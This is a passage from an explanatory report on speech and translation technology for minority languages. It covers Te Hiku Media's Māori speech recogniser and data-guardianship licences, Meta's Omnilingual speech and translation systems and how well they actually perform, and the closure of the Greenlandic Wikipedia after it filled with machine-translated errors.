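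So the low share of Papiamentu doesn't show that people have no use for it, especially people who know less English than university students do. Researchers could learn more by randomly varying the opening language and the order of the topics, and by giving people a real task, such as booking an appointment. The EU-funded project FOSTERLANG is working with minority-language communities in Europe to study their needs and everyday use of technology. It also plans to develop speech recognition and translation tools, so it could check whether people go on to use what they asked for.

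## Speech recognition owned by a Māori broadcaster: Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media is a radio station in the far north of New Zealand, founded in 1990 and owned by five tribes: Ngāti Kurī, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. It built its own speech recogniser for te reo Māori, the Māori language, and decides who may use it. In Australia, by contrast, an Indigenous committee advises on speech recognition models that Google will own.

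The Māori language declined rapidly between 1900 and 1950 under governments that suppressed it. Efforts to revive it have made progress since the 1970s, and it is now an official language.

### Boxes of cassettes

Te Hiku Media's own account, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), traces its digital work to a meeting in May 2013, where elders and other native speakers agreed that the station should move online. The station had been recording elders, ceremonies and community meetings for more than 20 years. About 84% of the tribes' members lived outside the Far North, so a website could reach many more of them.

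Te Hiku did not want to depend on YouTube or Facebook. Google's terms gave the company the right to make derivative works from uploads, which might include training software that it then sells. The platforms could also cut off a live stream that contained copyrighted music, even if the station had a licence to play it. Te Hiku therefore built its own platform, Whare Kōrero ("house of speech"). About 20 Māori stations now use it, according to *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a blog post by NVIDIA, which makes Te Hiku's chips.

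By 2017 staff had digitised thousands of hours of audio. They began transcribing interviews with elders and explaining the local expressions, but this was far too slow by hand. Speech recognition would help, but nobody was offering it for Māori. Keoni Mahelona, the station's chief technology officer, wrote in workshop slides that "Big tech didn't (yet) care" (Mahelona, 2022, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*). Te Hiku therefore knew from the start what it needed the software for, whereas little research has yet been done on what speakers of Aboriginal English need.

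### 310 hours in ten days

To gather training recordings, Te Hiku first explained the project to elders and asked them to come in and read phrases aloud. It also needed recordings of children, learners and middle-aged people, and far more speech than a few visitors could provide.

In 2018, Te Hiku Media used a government grant to start a project called Kōrero Māori ("speak Māori") and announced a competition. The team contacted every Māori community group it could find, including performing arts troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that sent in the most recordings. It had 310 hours within ten days, according to *Chicken-and-egg problem* (2022). NVIDIA's post adds that more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases. That averages about five and a half seconds per phrase and seven and a half minutes per person. One educator, Te Mihinga Komen, read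 4,000 phrases, or roughly six hours of speech.

Reading aloud saved a lot of transcription because the text already existed. Pava and colleagues estimate that transcribing a minute of audio can take up to an hour. At that rate, 310 hours would take one full-time worker about ten years. But people read more evenly than they talk, so the recordings were less like the interviews Te Hiku wanted to transcribe.

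The prize was small for a whole canoe club. Komen says another reason for taking part was Te Hiku's promise to contributors, which she recalls as "We look after it, but you still own your audio."

### From 27% errors to 10%

The station used these recordings to build an automatic speech recogniser, which *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) calls the first for Māori. It used DeepSpeech, free software from Mozilla built on a recurrent neural network, which processes audio in order and carries forward a summary of earlier audio. Te Hiku later switched to NVIDIA's version of Conformer, which combines a component that detects short patterns of sound with one that relates distant parts of a recording to each other.

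*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and the word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. The design and the data both changed, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. The 5,000 hours are probably not all Māori, since the team has also trained on English and artificial mixtures of the two languages.

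NVIDIA's post gives 92% accuracy for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. If accuracy means 100% minus the word error rate, the system makes 8 errors per hundred words in Māori and 18 in mixed speech. A podcast description from December 2025, Something for the People's *Peter-Lucas Jones*, gives only "over 90%" for Māori. Te Hiku does not seem to have published a newer figure for mixed speech.

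Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, said in 2024 that its tools recognised spoken Māori better than those of the big technology companies. That is plausible, but the station measures errors on a test it compiled itself. ElevenLabs, a speech software company, has published error rates on the Māori part of FLEURS, a public test: 42.3% for Google's Gemini Flash 2, 36.5% for OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 and 15.6% for its own Scribe v1. These rates can't be compared with Te Hiku's 10% because the tests differ, and newer models have come out since. To check Jones's claim, someone would have to run all the systems on the same recordings, preferably including some of elders from the Far North.

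### "Whakamua" and "haka mua"

Leoni and colleagues describe a model that Te Hiku refused to release even though its error rate had fallen. The model was meant to fix a fault in interview transcripts, where the text often stopped when a second person spoke and resumed when the first spoke again. The language specialists made a 60-minute test from radio news items, each with a presenter and two interview clips. The engineers then made extra training examples by joining recordings of different speakers.

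The new model handled changes of speaker better, but when the specialists read its transcripts, they found that it had lost earlier models' ability to spell a regional pronunciation correctly. Native speakers in the Far North often pronounce "wh" as "h", so "whakarongo" (listen) sounds like "hakarongo", though everyone spells it with "wh". The new model sometimes spelled such words as they sounded, turning "whakamua" (forward) into "haka mua", which makes no sense.

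An average can easily hide this kind of damage. Suppose a tenth of the words in a test come from northern speakers, and the old model gets 10% wrong for everybody. If the new one gets 20% wrong for the northerners and 8% for everyone else, the overall rate is:

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 8% = 9.2%

The model's score improved, but its errors on northern speakers doubled. Because Te Hiku answers to the five northern tribes, the team did not release the model. The team would have accepted another new fault, a confusion between "ko" and "kua" at the start of sentences, because either word was grammatical there.

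The team suspected that the cause was the 930 hours of English it had added to the training data. English words like "happy" may have made the model associate an "h" sound too strongly with the letter "h". The team then added about 90 more hours from Kōrero Māori, with speech from many regions, and over 500 hours of artificial code-switching. The problem went away and the overall error rate fell further, but because the team added both at once, it is unclear which of them worked. The episode is a good argument for letting people who know the dialect stop a release, because engineers who looked only at the error rate would have approved this one.

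### Two languages in one sentence

Many Māori speakers switch between Māori and English as they talk. Leaving English out would have avoided the trouble, but a Māori-only recogniser would have to transcribe each English word as a Māori one. Even with English in the training data, the 82% figure implies more than twice as many errors in mixed speech as in Māori alone.

Artificial examples are an easy way to get more training material, but they may be tidier than real conversation, in which people switch languages halfway through a sentence and put Māori names and nouns into English grammar. A fair test would count errors separately for the Māori words, the English words and the words next to each switch, because a system could otherwise do well on a mostly English interview while getting every Māori name wrong.

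Universities, for example, need transcription that handles English and Māori together. In *Te Reo Maori Transcription*, a request on the website of the lecture-recording company Echo360, a user explained that their institution taught no courses entirely in Māori, as far as they knew, so transcribing both languages together would be much more useful than transcribing Māori alone. The user pointed to Te Hiku's service, but the company marked the request "not planned".

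### What the licence permits

Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian of its recordings, not their owner. It has written Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) Licences for its tools. Papa Reo is a programming interface (API) that lets other software send audio to Te Hiku's models, Kaituhi is a transcription website, and Rongo is an app for practising pronunciation.

| Tool | Guardian of the recordings | What Te Hiku may do with them |
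|---|---|---|
| Papa Reo | Whoever submits them | Improve the service, if the guardian makes them available |
| Kaituhi | Whoever uploads them | The same |
| Rongo | Te Hiku, once a user chooses to share them | Improve its models and support Māori-led research |

Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, guardianship of the tool itself stays with the station. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, lists what users must agree not to do with it:

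- carry out surveillance or tracking
- build collections of Māori text or speech
- mine Māori data
- do anything else that conflicts with the principles of Māori data sovereignty

They have to sign a legally binding agreement before they get access. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* likewise prohibits using the website to build Māori datasets or language models. Without that rule, a company could run thousands of hours of Māori audio through Kaituhi and train a competing recogniser on the transcripts. It would get much of the value of Te Hiku's recordings without access to them.

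The Rongo app processes speech on the user's phone, and no data leaves the phone unless the user chooses to share it. If they do, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of the recordings, the model's scores and the user's progress in the app, and may use them only in line with its values and for the good of the Māori language.

Te Hiku does not release the data openly. Other people can ask for it, and Te Hiku handles their requests according to Māori custom, giving priority to Indigenous communities and their supporters. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) warns that the team is too small to answer everyone. Any benefit from the data must return to its source and go into the station's mission. The published terms set no formula for payments, so a contributor like Komen should expect better tools for her language rather than a royalty.

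The station also calls its terms a "living license" and reserves the right to change them, so people who read phrases aloud in 2018 are trusting the institution at least as much as the wording. Their trust is complicated because they came from all over the country, while Te Hiku answers to five tribes in one region. Te Taka Keegan and Kingsley Eng of the University of Waikato gave ownership to a more narrowly defined group. They built a synthetic voice for one dialect on the condition that its speakers own the voice and everything behind it, according to *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026).

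A contract binds only those who sign it. New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. Kukutai concludes that the best defence may be Māori communities themselves. Some now also rely on encryption. RNZ (2026), the public radio broadcaster, reports on Te Pā Tūwatawata, a Māori-led storage network that encrypts data end to end so that outsiders can't read it.

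### Open release, sale or permission

Te Hiku had other choices. The attribution licence that Lincoln University (2024) uses for its Living Heritage website lets anyone share, adapt and build on the material, even commercially, as long as they give credit. Te Hiku could also have sold its recordings. For a large developer, the differences would be roughly these:

| Could the developer… | Open attribution licence | Sale | Te Hiku's terms |
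|---|---|---|---|
| Train a commercial recogniser? | Yes, with credit | Yes, if the contract covers it | Only if Te Hiku agrees |
| Pass the recordings on? | Yes, with credit | Depends on the contract | Only if Te Hiku agrees |
| Use them for surveillance? | Nothing in the licence prevents it | Depends on the contract | No |
| What would it owe in return? | Credit | The agreed price | Benefits for the source of the data |

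A sale can be better or worse than open release, depending on the contract. A careful contract could include royalties and ban surveillance, while an exclusive one could stop the community from using its own recordings. Gazibara warns that a buyer could shape the future of the language through its tools, and that Māori might miss out on the income. The Australian project falls in between, since the university keeps the recordings and Google gets a commercial licence.

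Releasing the data openly would help small developers too. A Māori school could build a reading app without asking permission, and researchers could check Te Hiku's accuracy figures. The station argues that most Indigenous people lack the computers and staff to use open data, so companies that have both would gain most.

Te Hiku does not give away its recordings, but it does depend on other people's openness, since it built its recogniser with free software from Mozilla and NVIDIA. NVIDIA gives away software that runs on the chips it sells, whereas a station that gave away its recordings would have little left to bargain with. Unlike the software, the recordings also contain the voices of people's relatives.

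### Consent from a whole family

An elder's radio story may include relatives, ancestors and places, and she can't consent for all of them. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* quotes the view that owning data individually is "a very Pākehā" idea (Pākehā are New Zealanders of European descent), because the members of a family or tribe hold its knowledge jointly. Moorkens and Jannet describe the same principle in the Māori data sovereignty movement, which treats language data as a taonga, or treasure, that belongs to the group. A person who uploads a recording under an open licence decides for everybody in it, and can't take back the copies.

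Control also lets speakers influence quality. Jones complained that global companies accepted a much lower standard of Māori pronunciation and involved no proficient speakers in making their tools (NZ Herald, 2024). The "haka mua" model is an example of what proficient speakers can catch.

### Missing from the phone in your pocket

But most people use the speech recognition that came with their phone, and few will open a separate website to dictate a text message. If Apple and Google can't use the best Māori recordings, their products may continue to handle the language badly. Jones said at a business forum in 2025 that speakers of small languages are locked out of new technology when they lack large datasets, which "further marginalises our language" (Harley, 2025, *Teaching the machines to speak*).

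Te Hiku's practical reply is Papa Reo, which lets a company send audio and get a transcript back without holding Te Hiku's recordings. Echo360 could in principle have used it. The published request gives no reason why it won't, and a small market is as likely a reason as the licence. Still, a large company would have to rely on a small team in Kaitaia. It would also have to promise not to build Māori datasets, which is awkward for a business that improves its products with customers' data.

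Kirikowhai Mikaere, who works for the data group of the national tribal leaders' forum, gave a broader answer when the group published AI guidelines in 2025. She said Māori data sovereignty is "really not about restriction" but about being distinctive in a global market (RNZ, 2025, *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*). She may prove right about tourism or design, but being distinctive doesn't help someone whose phone can't take dictation in Māori today.

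For Māori, though, events have weakened the objection. Companies have built systems that transcribe the language with varying success, and the leading chatbots write it well, all without Te Hiku's permission. In July 2026 Google announced better pronunciation of Māori place names in its maps after working with the Māori Language Commission (Tukaki, 2026, in *#tereo*). The commission hopes that people who hear the names said properly will learn to say them. Te Ao Māori News' *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (2026) notes that there is only one generic voice for now.

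The same developments limit what control can achieve. Te Hiku's licence can't stop a company from learning Māori from public websites, so in practice it protects speech that is rare there, such as elders' voices and northern pronunciation. A language with almost nothing online faces a harder choice, because no mass product will support it if its only archive stays closed, but once the archive is open, the community can never take the recordings back.

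### Archives and classrooms first

Archives have the clearest need for the technology. The University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) describes how the Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound began testing Te Hiku's transcription on its recordings. Ngā Taonga, the national audiovisual archive, had also tried it and found it useful for cataloguing and for families who asked for transcripts of their relatives speaking.

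In 2024 RNZ, for which Ngā Taonga stores old broadcasts, let Te Hiku train its tools on them. It was the first time the broadcaster had opened its archive for AI development. The two organisations had signed an outline agreement the previous December, and Ngā Taonga then consulted Māori individuals and tribes. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) lists the resulting conditions:

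- Nobody makes money from access to the recordings.
- Te Hiku receives only material that has already been on air and has no restrictions.
- It may not rebroadcast or reuse the material beyond what the parties agreed.
- The parties review how well the tools handle dialects and names that are no longer in use.

RNZ planned to use Papa Reo in its own work, partly to make its online audio easier to search. Te Hiku accepted the same kind of limits from another guardian that it sets for its own users.

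In 2021, teachers in the Bay of Plenty got an app that used Te Hiku's software to transcribe their spoken Māori, according to Scoop's *World-leading App To Train Teachers In Te Reo Māori*. *Towards Automatic Marking of Pepeha* (Watson, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compared how trained markers and a recogniser called Arero scored the same recordings of 304 people giving a pepeha, a set form of self-introduction. Comparisons like this matter because a pronunciation app that marks a northern "h" as a mistake would teach learners to avoid their grandparents' accent. Linguists can also use the technology through NZILBB's *Papa Reo*, a free program from a New Zealand research institute that connects other software to the API.

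There seem to be no published figures for how many people use Kaituhi or Rongo, and there is little evidence that banks, clinics or government services use Te Hiku's recogniser. That fits its purpose, since almost all Māori speakers also know English and the station wants above all to pass on the way native speakers talk. The recogniser makes more of digital life available in Māori, but it was never mainly a way to help people who can't use English.

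### Thirty years of preparation

Other communities may find the ten-day competition hard to copy. Te Hiku already had an archive with about 1,000 hours of native speakers, some born in the late 19th century, and listeners who had known the station for nearly three decades. Tribal radio itself had come out of years of protest and court cases over the government's duty to the language. Māori also make up about 17% of New Zealand's population, which gives them more political weight than most Indigenous peoples have.

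Public money paid for much of the rest. In 2019 the government awarded Te Hiku 13 million New Zealand dollars for Papa Reo, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. That is nearly $1.9 million a year over seven years, enough for a permanent team. In 2024 Te Hiku had eleven people working on data science, nine of them Indigenous.

Few of the communities in earlier sections have all of this. Southern Kurdish lacks both recordings and a supportive state, and Louisiana Creole has very few speakers. Nigerian Pidgin has plenty of speakers and broadcasters, but no official status and no tribal body that could act as guardian for 100 million people. The Aboriginal English project has trusted researchers, but Google funds it.

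Papa Reo is meant to help other communities develop speech tools more quickly. Te Hiku has started extending its tools to Hawaiian, which is closely related to Māori, and NVIDIA's post mentions a similar project among the Mohawk in Canada. Jones also wants small Indigenous-owned computing centres, so that communities can process recordings locally. Languages related to Māori may benefit from Te Hiku's models, but Mohawk speakers will mostly have to adopt its method and licence and collect their own speech recordings.

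To stay independent of technology companies, Te Hiku has also had to depend on the state. The seven-year funding for Papa Reo began in 2020 and is nearly over. The 2026 budget contains $48 million over four years for Māori broadcasting (New Zealand Government, *Budget invests in the future of te reo Māori*, 2026), but that money is for the whole sector, and new programmes and training will compete for it.

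## Company systems that cover more than a thousand languages

Meta, the owner of Facebook, trains single models to handle more than 1,600 languages, whereas Te Hiku Media built its speech recogniser for one. Meta released a speech recogniser in November 2025 and described a translation system in March 2026. Few of the languages covered have an institution like Te Hiku developing tools for them, so Meta's systems may be the only ones available to many speakers for years.

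### One model, many languages

Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, built the translation system from Llama 3, a general language model that Meta had already trained. They enlarged its vocabulary of tokens so that it could cope better with neglected scripts, then continued its training on a mixture of sources:

- web pages and PDFs in more than 2,000 languages, with at most 50,000 documents from any one of them
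- Bible translations in about 1,600 languages
- dictionary entries in about 1,000
- existing collections of translated sentences, including one that covers 41 creoles
- artificial sentence pairs, which a model made by translating text that existed in only one language

Finally they commissioned new translations, which now cover 108 languages with very little data.

The Bible is convenient training data because its verses are numbered, so a program can match the verses of any two translations by number alone. But the language is often old and formal, and Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to write this way will sound very unnatural.

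The model uses the same internal numbers for every language, so what it learns from one Maya language can help it with another. But the languages also share the model's limited capacity, and engineers have long found that quality tends to fall as they add more languages, a problem they call the curse of multilinguality.

Engineers also have to decide how often the model practises each language. *Omnilingual ASR*, the paper on Meta's speech recogniser, gives the rule:

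share of training ∝ (hours of speech in the language)^β

The setting β controls how much training favours languages with more recordings. Suppose one language has 1,000 hours of recordings and another has 10. The language with 10 hours makes up 1% of the training audio if β is 1 and half if β is 0, but reaching half means repeating the same ten hours many times. Meta set β at 0.25 within each collection of recordings, which would give that language 24%.

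In a trial on languages with under ten hours of speech, a model with no such boost got 26.4% of characters wrong, compared with 23.1% for a model with the chosen settings. Equal shares lowered the error rate on these languages further, to 21.1%, but made the model worse on noisy recordings.

Before training on transcripts, the speech model learned the patterns of speech sounds from 4.3 million hours of untranscribed audio. Meta also paid for new recordings. It aimed to cover 350 to 400 languages, with ten native speakers per language and an hour of speech from each speaker. Speakers chose from more than 1,500 prompts, such as whether a few close friends are better than many acquaintances. One speaker started by imagining life as a bird and went on to describe how the local birds nest.

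### From 200 languages to 1,600

Meta's earlier translation system, No Language Left Behind (NLLB), was released in 2022 and covered about 200 languages. It showed that one model could translate that many without a severe loss of quality. Researchers around the world still adapt it to their own languages.

At the same time, Google researchers were exploring translation models for up to 1,000 languages. Alastruey and colleagues write that this work never led to a lasting system, but they work for a competitor. Google researchers have since published professional translations into more than 100 under-represented languages. The company's Universal Speech Model was trained on untranscribed YouTube audio in about 300 languages, but on transcribed speech in only about 100.

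Chatbots acquire languages less deliberately, from whatever happens to be in their training text. Alastruey and colleagues compared their system with open models from OpenAI and Google, but not with the companies' closed chatbots. They used Bouquet, the set of everyday sentences on which the Melbourne team tested its Pacific system, which now covers 275 languages. The average chrF++ scores were:

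| System | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilingual translation (8 billion parameters) | 40.6 | 32.8 |
| NLLB | 37.9 | 31.3 |
| OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B | 38.3 | 30.8 |
| Google's Gemma 3 | 39.4 | 28.9 |
| Google's MADLAD | 36.0 | 26.6 |

NLLB still wrote these languages slightly better than the newer general models. Alastruey and colleagues take this as a sign that developers, including Meta, still invest too little in models' ability to write small languages. The smallest Omnilingual model, with only a billion parameters, scored slightly higher than a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and would cost a clinic or school far less to run.

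The leading closed chatbots would probably score higher than their open counterparts, but their support is also uneven. In the *NaijaFacts* test, they gave weaker answers in Yorùbá than in English.

### How many languages pass

By Massoud and Ahmadi's count, NLLB lists 204 languages and Omnilingual translation 1,681. The test results look rather different:

| System | Listed | Tested | Test | Result |
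|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, into English | 204 | 1,560 | Bible verses | 221 passable, about 130 of them good |
| Omnilingual translation, into English | 1,681 | 1,560 | Bible verses | 440 passable, about 130 of them good |
| Omnilingual translation, from English | 1,681 | 1,560 | Bible verses | About 1,200 clearly better than random |
| Omnilingual speech recognition | Over 1,600 | 1,570 | Recordings, mostly religious | 1,237 with at most 10% of characters wrong |
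| Google's Universal Speech Model | About 100 | 102 | Sentences read aloud | No pass mark; 6.5% of characters wrong on average |
| OpenAI's Whisper | 99 | 81 | Sentences read aloud | No pass mark; 22.6% of characters wrong on average |

For translation into English, the labels "passable" and "good" are based on predicted human ratings. Raters for 1,560 languages would be hard to hire, so the researchers had people rate translations from a smaller set of languages on a scale from 1 to 5. They then fitted a curve relating those ratings to scores from MetricX, a program that compares a translation with a human one. They had the models translate verses from the Gospel of John and used the curve to predict how people would rate the results.

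An average score of 2.5 counts as passable, which roughly means that the core meaning comes across in most sentences, and 3.5 counts as good. Translation is passable for 28% of the languages tested and good for 8%. Since NLLB, Meta has doubled the number of languages that an English reader can roughly follow in translation, but has hardly changed the number it translates well.

Even these figures may be generous, because the model trained on other books of the Bible in many of the same languages.

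A system can also work in languages that its developer does not list as supported. The Bible test included only about 150 of NLLB's listed languages, but NLLB reached the passable mark in 221. At least 70 of those were therefore languages Meta had never claimed to support. NLLB could presumably translate them because they resemble languages it was trained on.

As with creoles, translation into the smaller languages is harder. For the older models, quality fell to nearly random after 300 to 400 languages. Omnilingual translation stayed above that level for about 1,200, but that is a very low standard. Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that, for most of these languages, no automatic measure can show whether the sentences are grammatical or natural. All the models also tended to answer in the wrong language.

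### Ratings by people

Human raters have judged the translation system in 57 directions, such as Spanish to Tzotzil, a Maya language of southern Mexico. They compared it with whichever rival had scored best on the automatic measures. "Larger" languages here are those with at least a million translated sentences for training.

| Direction | Number | Omnilingual | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between larger languages | 16 | 4.03 | 3.45 |
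| From larger to smaller | 18 | 2.99 | 1.61 |
| From smaller to larger | 15 | 3.26 | 2.69 |
| Between smaller languages | 8 | 2.96 | 2.66 |

The most impressive improvement is in the second row, where translations into the smaller languages went from mostly useless to roughly passable. Some of the biggest gains were in Wolof and in a Mixtec language of Mexico. But a rating of 3 still means many sentences are mistranslated, and a reader who doesn't know the original language can't tell which ones. In three translation directions, including Spanish to Tzotzil and Purépecha to Spanish, most translations from both systems got the lowest possible rating.

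Testing only with English would be a mistake, because the language of government for many Indigenous people in Mexico and Guatemala is Spanish. Alastruey and colleagues therefore paired such Indigenous languages with Spanish in some of their data and tests. Their rating study covers only 80 language varieties, and Meta ran it on its own system. Massoud and Ahmadi write that the gap between the claimed and actual abilities of such models "remains largely unmeasured". Independent tests with native speakers seem scarce at this scale.

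### Reading scripture and talking normally

Meta's speech recogniser looks much more successful, since it met its target of getting at most 10% of characters wrong in nearly four-fifths of the languages tested. The result depends heavily on how much transcribed speech each language had.

| Training speech | Languages tested | Met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50 hours | 249 | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 (95%) |
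| Under 10 hours | 546 | 195 (36%) |

The target is also lenient. With one character in ten wrong, about 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵) would contain a mistake if errors fell at random. Real errors cluster in difficult words, so the real share would be lower, but a text message with even a quarter of its words misspelled would take some effort to read.

For most of the languages, these averages use recordings from MMS-lab, a mainly religious collection covering more than 1,000 languages. People reading scripture aloud speak clearly and use a limited vocabulary. To find out how much this matters, Meta's team trained one model without the new conversational recordings and another with them. Even in 13 languages for which the older collections already contained transcribed speech, the first model got 39.5% of characters wrong when people talked naturally, compared with 11.5% for the second.

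By most definitions the first model supported all 13 languages. A person dictating a message to it would have given up.

On the sentences read aloud, Meta's largest model got 5.6% of characters wrong on average, compared with 22.6% for Whisper, but Meta had trained on other recordings from the same collection. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, leaving out that collection raised the error rate from 12% to 21%. Meta's advantage is probably real, because Whisper does so badly on many of the less common languages, but it is smaller than the two averages suggest.

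### Text under the wrong name

A model can also fail because the text it learned from was in the wrong language. *Quality at a Glance*, an audit of large web collections led by Julia Kreutzer, found in the early 2020s that mislabelling was common. According to Massoud and Ahmadi's summary, poor data disproportionately affected smaller languages, so sentence counts overstated how much usable text they had.

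Newly commissioned recordings can be mislabelled too. Meta asked speakers recruited by one supplier whether the speech and writing in another supplier's samples were acceptable forms of their language. The check covered 206 languages and found wrong labels in 20. Arabic and Fula, a group of West African varieties, were especially difficult. The check used only a few files per language, so it can't show how much of the full collection is mislabelled.

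It is easy to label a recording with the wrong language because one language may have several names, and its speakers may use yet another. These mistakes are also hard for an outsider to notice, since a mislabelled recording still adds a language to the total.

### Sixteen words for a cousin

Some failures would remain even with perfect labels and plenty of data. In *Diversity and Language Technology*, Helm, Bella and colleagues (2023) use the term "techno-linguistic bias" for design that prevents a tool from representing a language adequately. They distinguish this from bias in what a text says about people. They think it usually arises because developers design a system around English and then extend it to other languages without rethinking the design.

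Their clearest example is the lexical gap, where one language has no word for something that has a common word in another. English has one word for a cousin, while a speaker in South India may have to choose among 16, depending on the cousin's sex and age and whether the cousin is related through the mother or the father. Using the right word is basic politeness.

Suppose a system has to translate the English sentence "My cousin is coming tomorrow" into a language that has different words for different kinds of cousin. The English doesn't specify which kind, so the system has to guess, and will tend towards whichever term was most common in its training text. A system that translates between two South Indian languages by way of English loses the distinction even though both languages have it. The error would barely lower an automatic score, because only one word is wrong.

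Meta's team faced a milder version of this problem when it commissioned translations. The English "you" shows neither gender nor number, so the team gave its translators whole paragraphs with notes on who was speaking and how formally. This improves the training data, but someone who pastes a single sentence into an app provides no such notes. The app could prompt the user to specify which cousin is meant before it translates, but that would require a different design from one that only takes in text and returns a translation.

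Helm and colleagues connect such gaps to a broader injustice, in which some communities' ways of understanding the world count for less. A single wrong kinship term is weak evidence for this, but the argument is stronger when schoolbooks or official forms are translated in bulk, because children may then meet the English categories more often than their own.

### Why a list is a poor measure

Chang (2026), in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, examines what it should mean to support a language, using Hakka, a Chinese language whose speakers in Taiwan have been shifting to other languages. A model may nominally write a minority language but spell it inconsistently, replace its words with those of the dominant language, or respond in culturally inappropriate ways. Chang argues that listing a language as supported does not give its speakers equal use of the tool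 if these problems force them to switch languages to finish a task.

Chang regards switching as a failure only when people would have preferred to continue in Hakka, since multilingual people often mix languages because they like to or because it is useful. The amount of this extra, unwanted switching would be a much better measure than the number of languages supported. Researchers could collect it fairly easily by giving bilingual people the same task in both languages, asking which they would rather use, and counting how many end up using the other.

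The paper is a set of proposals, and Chang tested no Hakka tools. One hypothesis is that speakers who are willing to use their own language switch to the dominant one because the tools work poorly. This is consistent with the behaviour of the students in Curaçao and Aruba who mostly wrote to a chatbot in English, but they may have had other reasons.

Chang also warns that better support can make a language less varied. In one experiment the paper cites, language models rewrote texts and kept the content but reduced the variety of the writing. Those texts were not in Hakka, so we don't know whether the same happens to Hakka dialects.

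### Greenlandic Wikipedia

Poor support can do harm as well as disappoint people. Greenlandic, an official language of Greenland, has about 60,000 speakers. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, people who don't speak the language used machine translation to write much of its Wikipedia, and the results contained grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd claims. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the edition, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders.

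In September 2025 a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee announced that the committee had accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia, according to a forum copy of Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025). Only one or two Greenlanders had contributed to it in two decades. The member said the nonsense in its articles had come first from experimental translation programs and more recently from AI tools like Google Translate. The one active administrator had been finding and deleting such articles, but had no community to help. Any remaining content was to move to the Incubator, where volunteers develop new editions.

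The harm can then feed on itself:

1. A company adds Greenlandic to a translation menu before the output is reliable.
2. Someone who can't read Greenlandic uses it to write an article, perhaps with good intentions.
3. Developers collect the article as an example of Greenlandic, since Wikipedia is a standard source of training text.
4. The next model learns the invented words and offers them to the next user.

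Bad translations online do less harm to a large language than to a small one. If a language had a million words of genuine text online and volunteers added half a million words of bad translation, a third of the text a model learns from would be bad translation. The same half a million words would make no noticeable difference to English, whose Wikipedia also has far more editors to catch them.

The first two steps are well documented, and not only in Greenland. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. It is less certain that models then repeat the errors. Chang cites an experiment in which models trained repeatedly on machine-written text lost variety in their vocabulary, grammar and meaning, but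 the experiment did not trace an invented Greenlandic word from an article into a model's output. Researchers could look for such words in the output of models trained before and after the articles appeared.

Closing the edition would keep new articles out of future datasets, though older datasets will still contain copies of existing ones. A translation company could do more by waiting to release a language until speakers have checked the output, or by telling users plainly that the output isn't fit to publish.

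### The case for building them anyway

Meta answers much of this criticism by saying that leaving a language out is also a decision. More than 500 of the languages in its speech recogniser had never been in any such system. The team argues that modest accuracy can make an archive of oral history searchable, and that young people may turn away from a language that their devices don't support. The first argument is convincing, because someone looking for a grandmother's stories needs only enough correct words to find the right recording. It doesn't extend to medical advice or benefit forms, where one wrong word may matter.

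The company can also point out that users can adapt its speech models, which are free to download. The smallest can run on low-power devices. One version can attempt a language it has never been trained to transcribe if the user supplies a few recordings with their transcripts. In a test on 32 languages left out of its training, this version got 14.4% of characters wrong when given ten examples, compared with 26.3% for the better of two ordinary models. In German, one of the 32 languages, a model wrote "was kommt als nächstes" (what comes next) as "vas komt als nekstes" without examples, but spelled every word correctly with them.

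Retraining works better than examples if a community has several hours of transcribed speech. Meta's team tried this in 11 languages. These are the percentages of characters that the smallest model got wrong before and after retraining, with those of the largest model for comparison:

| Language | Hours of speech | Before | After | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Sorbian (Germany) | 9.1 | 10.4 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
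| Dhivehi (Maldives) | 7.6 | 19.2 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Aja (Benin and Togo) | 9.5 | 22.0 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Igo (Togo) | 7.2 | 44.3 | 18.8 | 24.3 |
| Eloyi (Nigeria) | 7.6 | 33.5 | 32.5 | 38.9 |

In most of the 11 languages, a small specialised model performed about as well as, or better than, a model more than twenty times its size. Performance in Eloyi hardly improved, so the method doesn't always work.

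Adapting the translation system also helped. Alastruey and colleagues picked 20 languages that it handled badly, including Nigerian Pidgin and Mam, the language of the woman who struggled with the border app in Nogales. They retrained the model on translations in these languages and let it look up similar sentences while translating. The average chrF++ score rose from 24.1 to 29.3 for translation from English and from 29.9 to 36.7 for translation into English. Llama 3, adapted in the same way, still scored lower than the Omnilingual model had before adaptation, which is good evidence that the broad training was worth doing.

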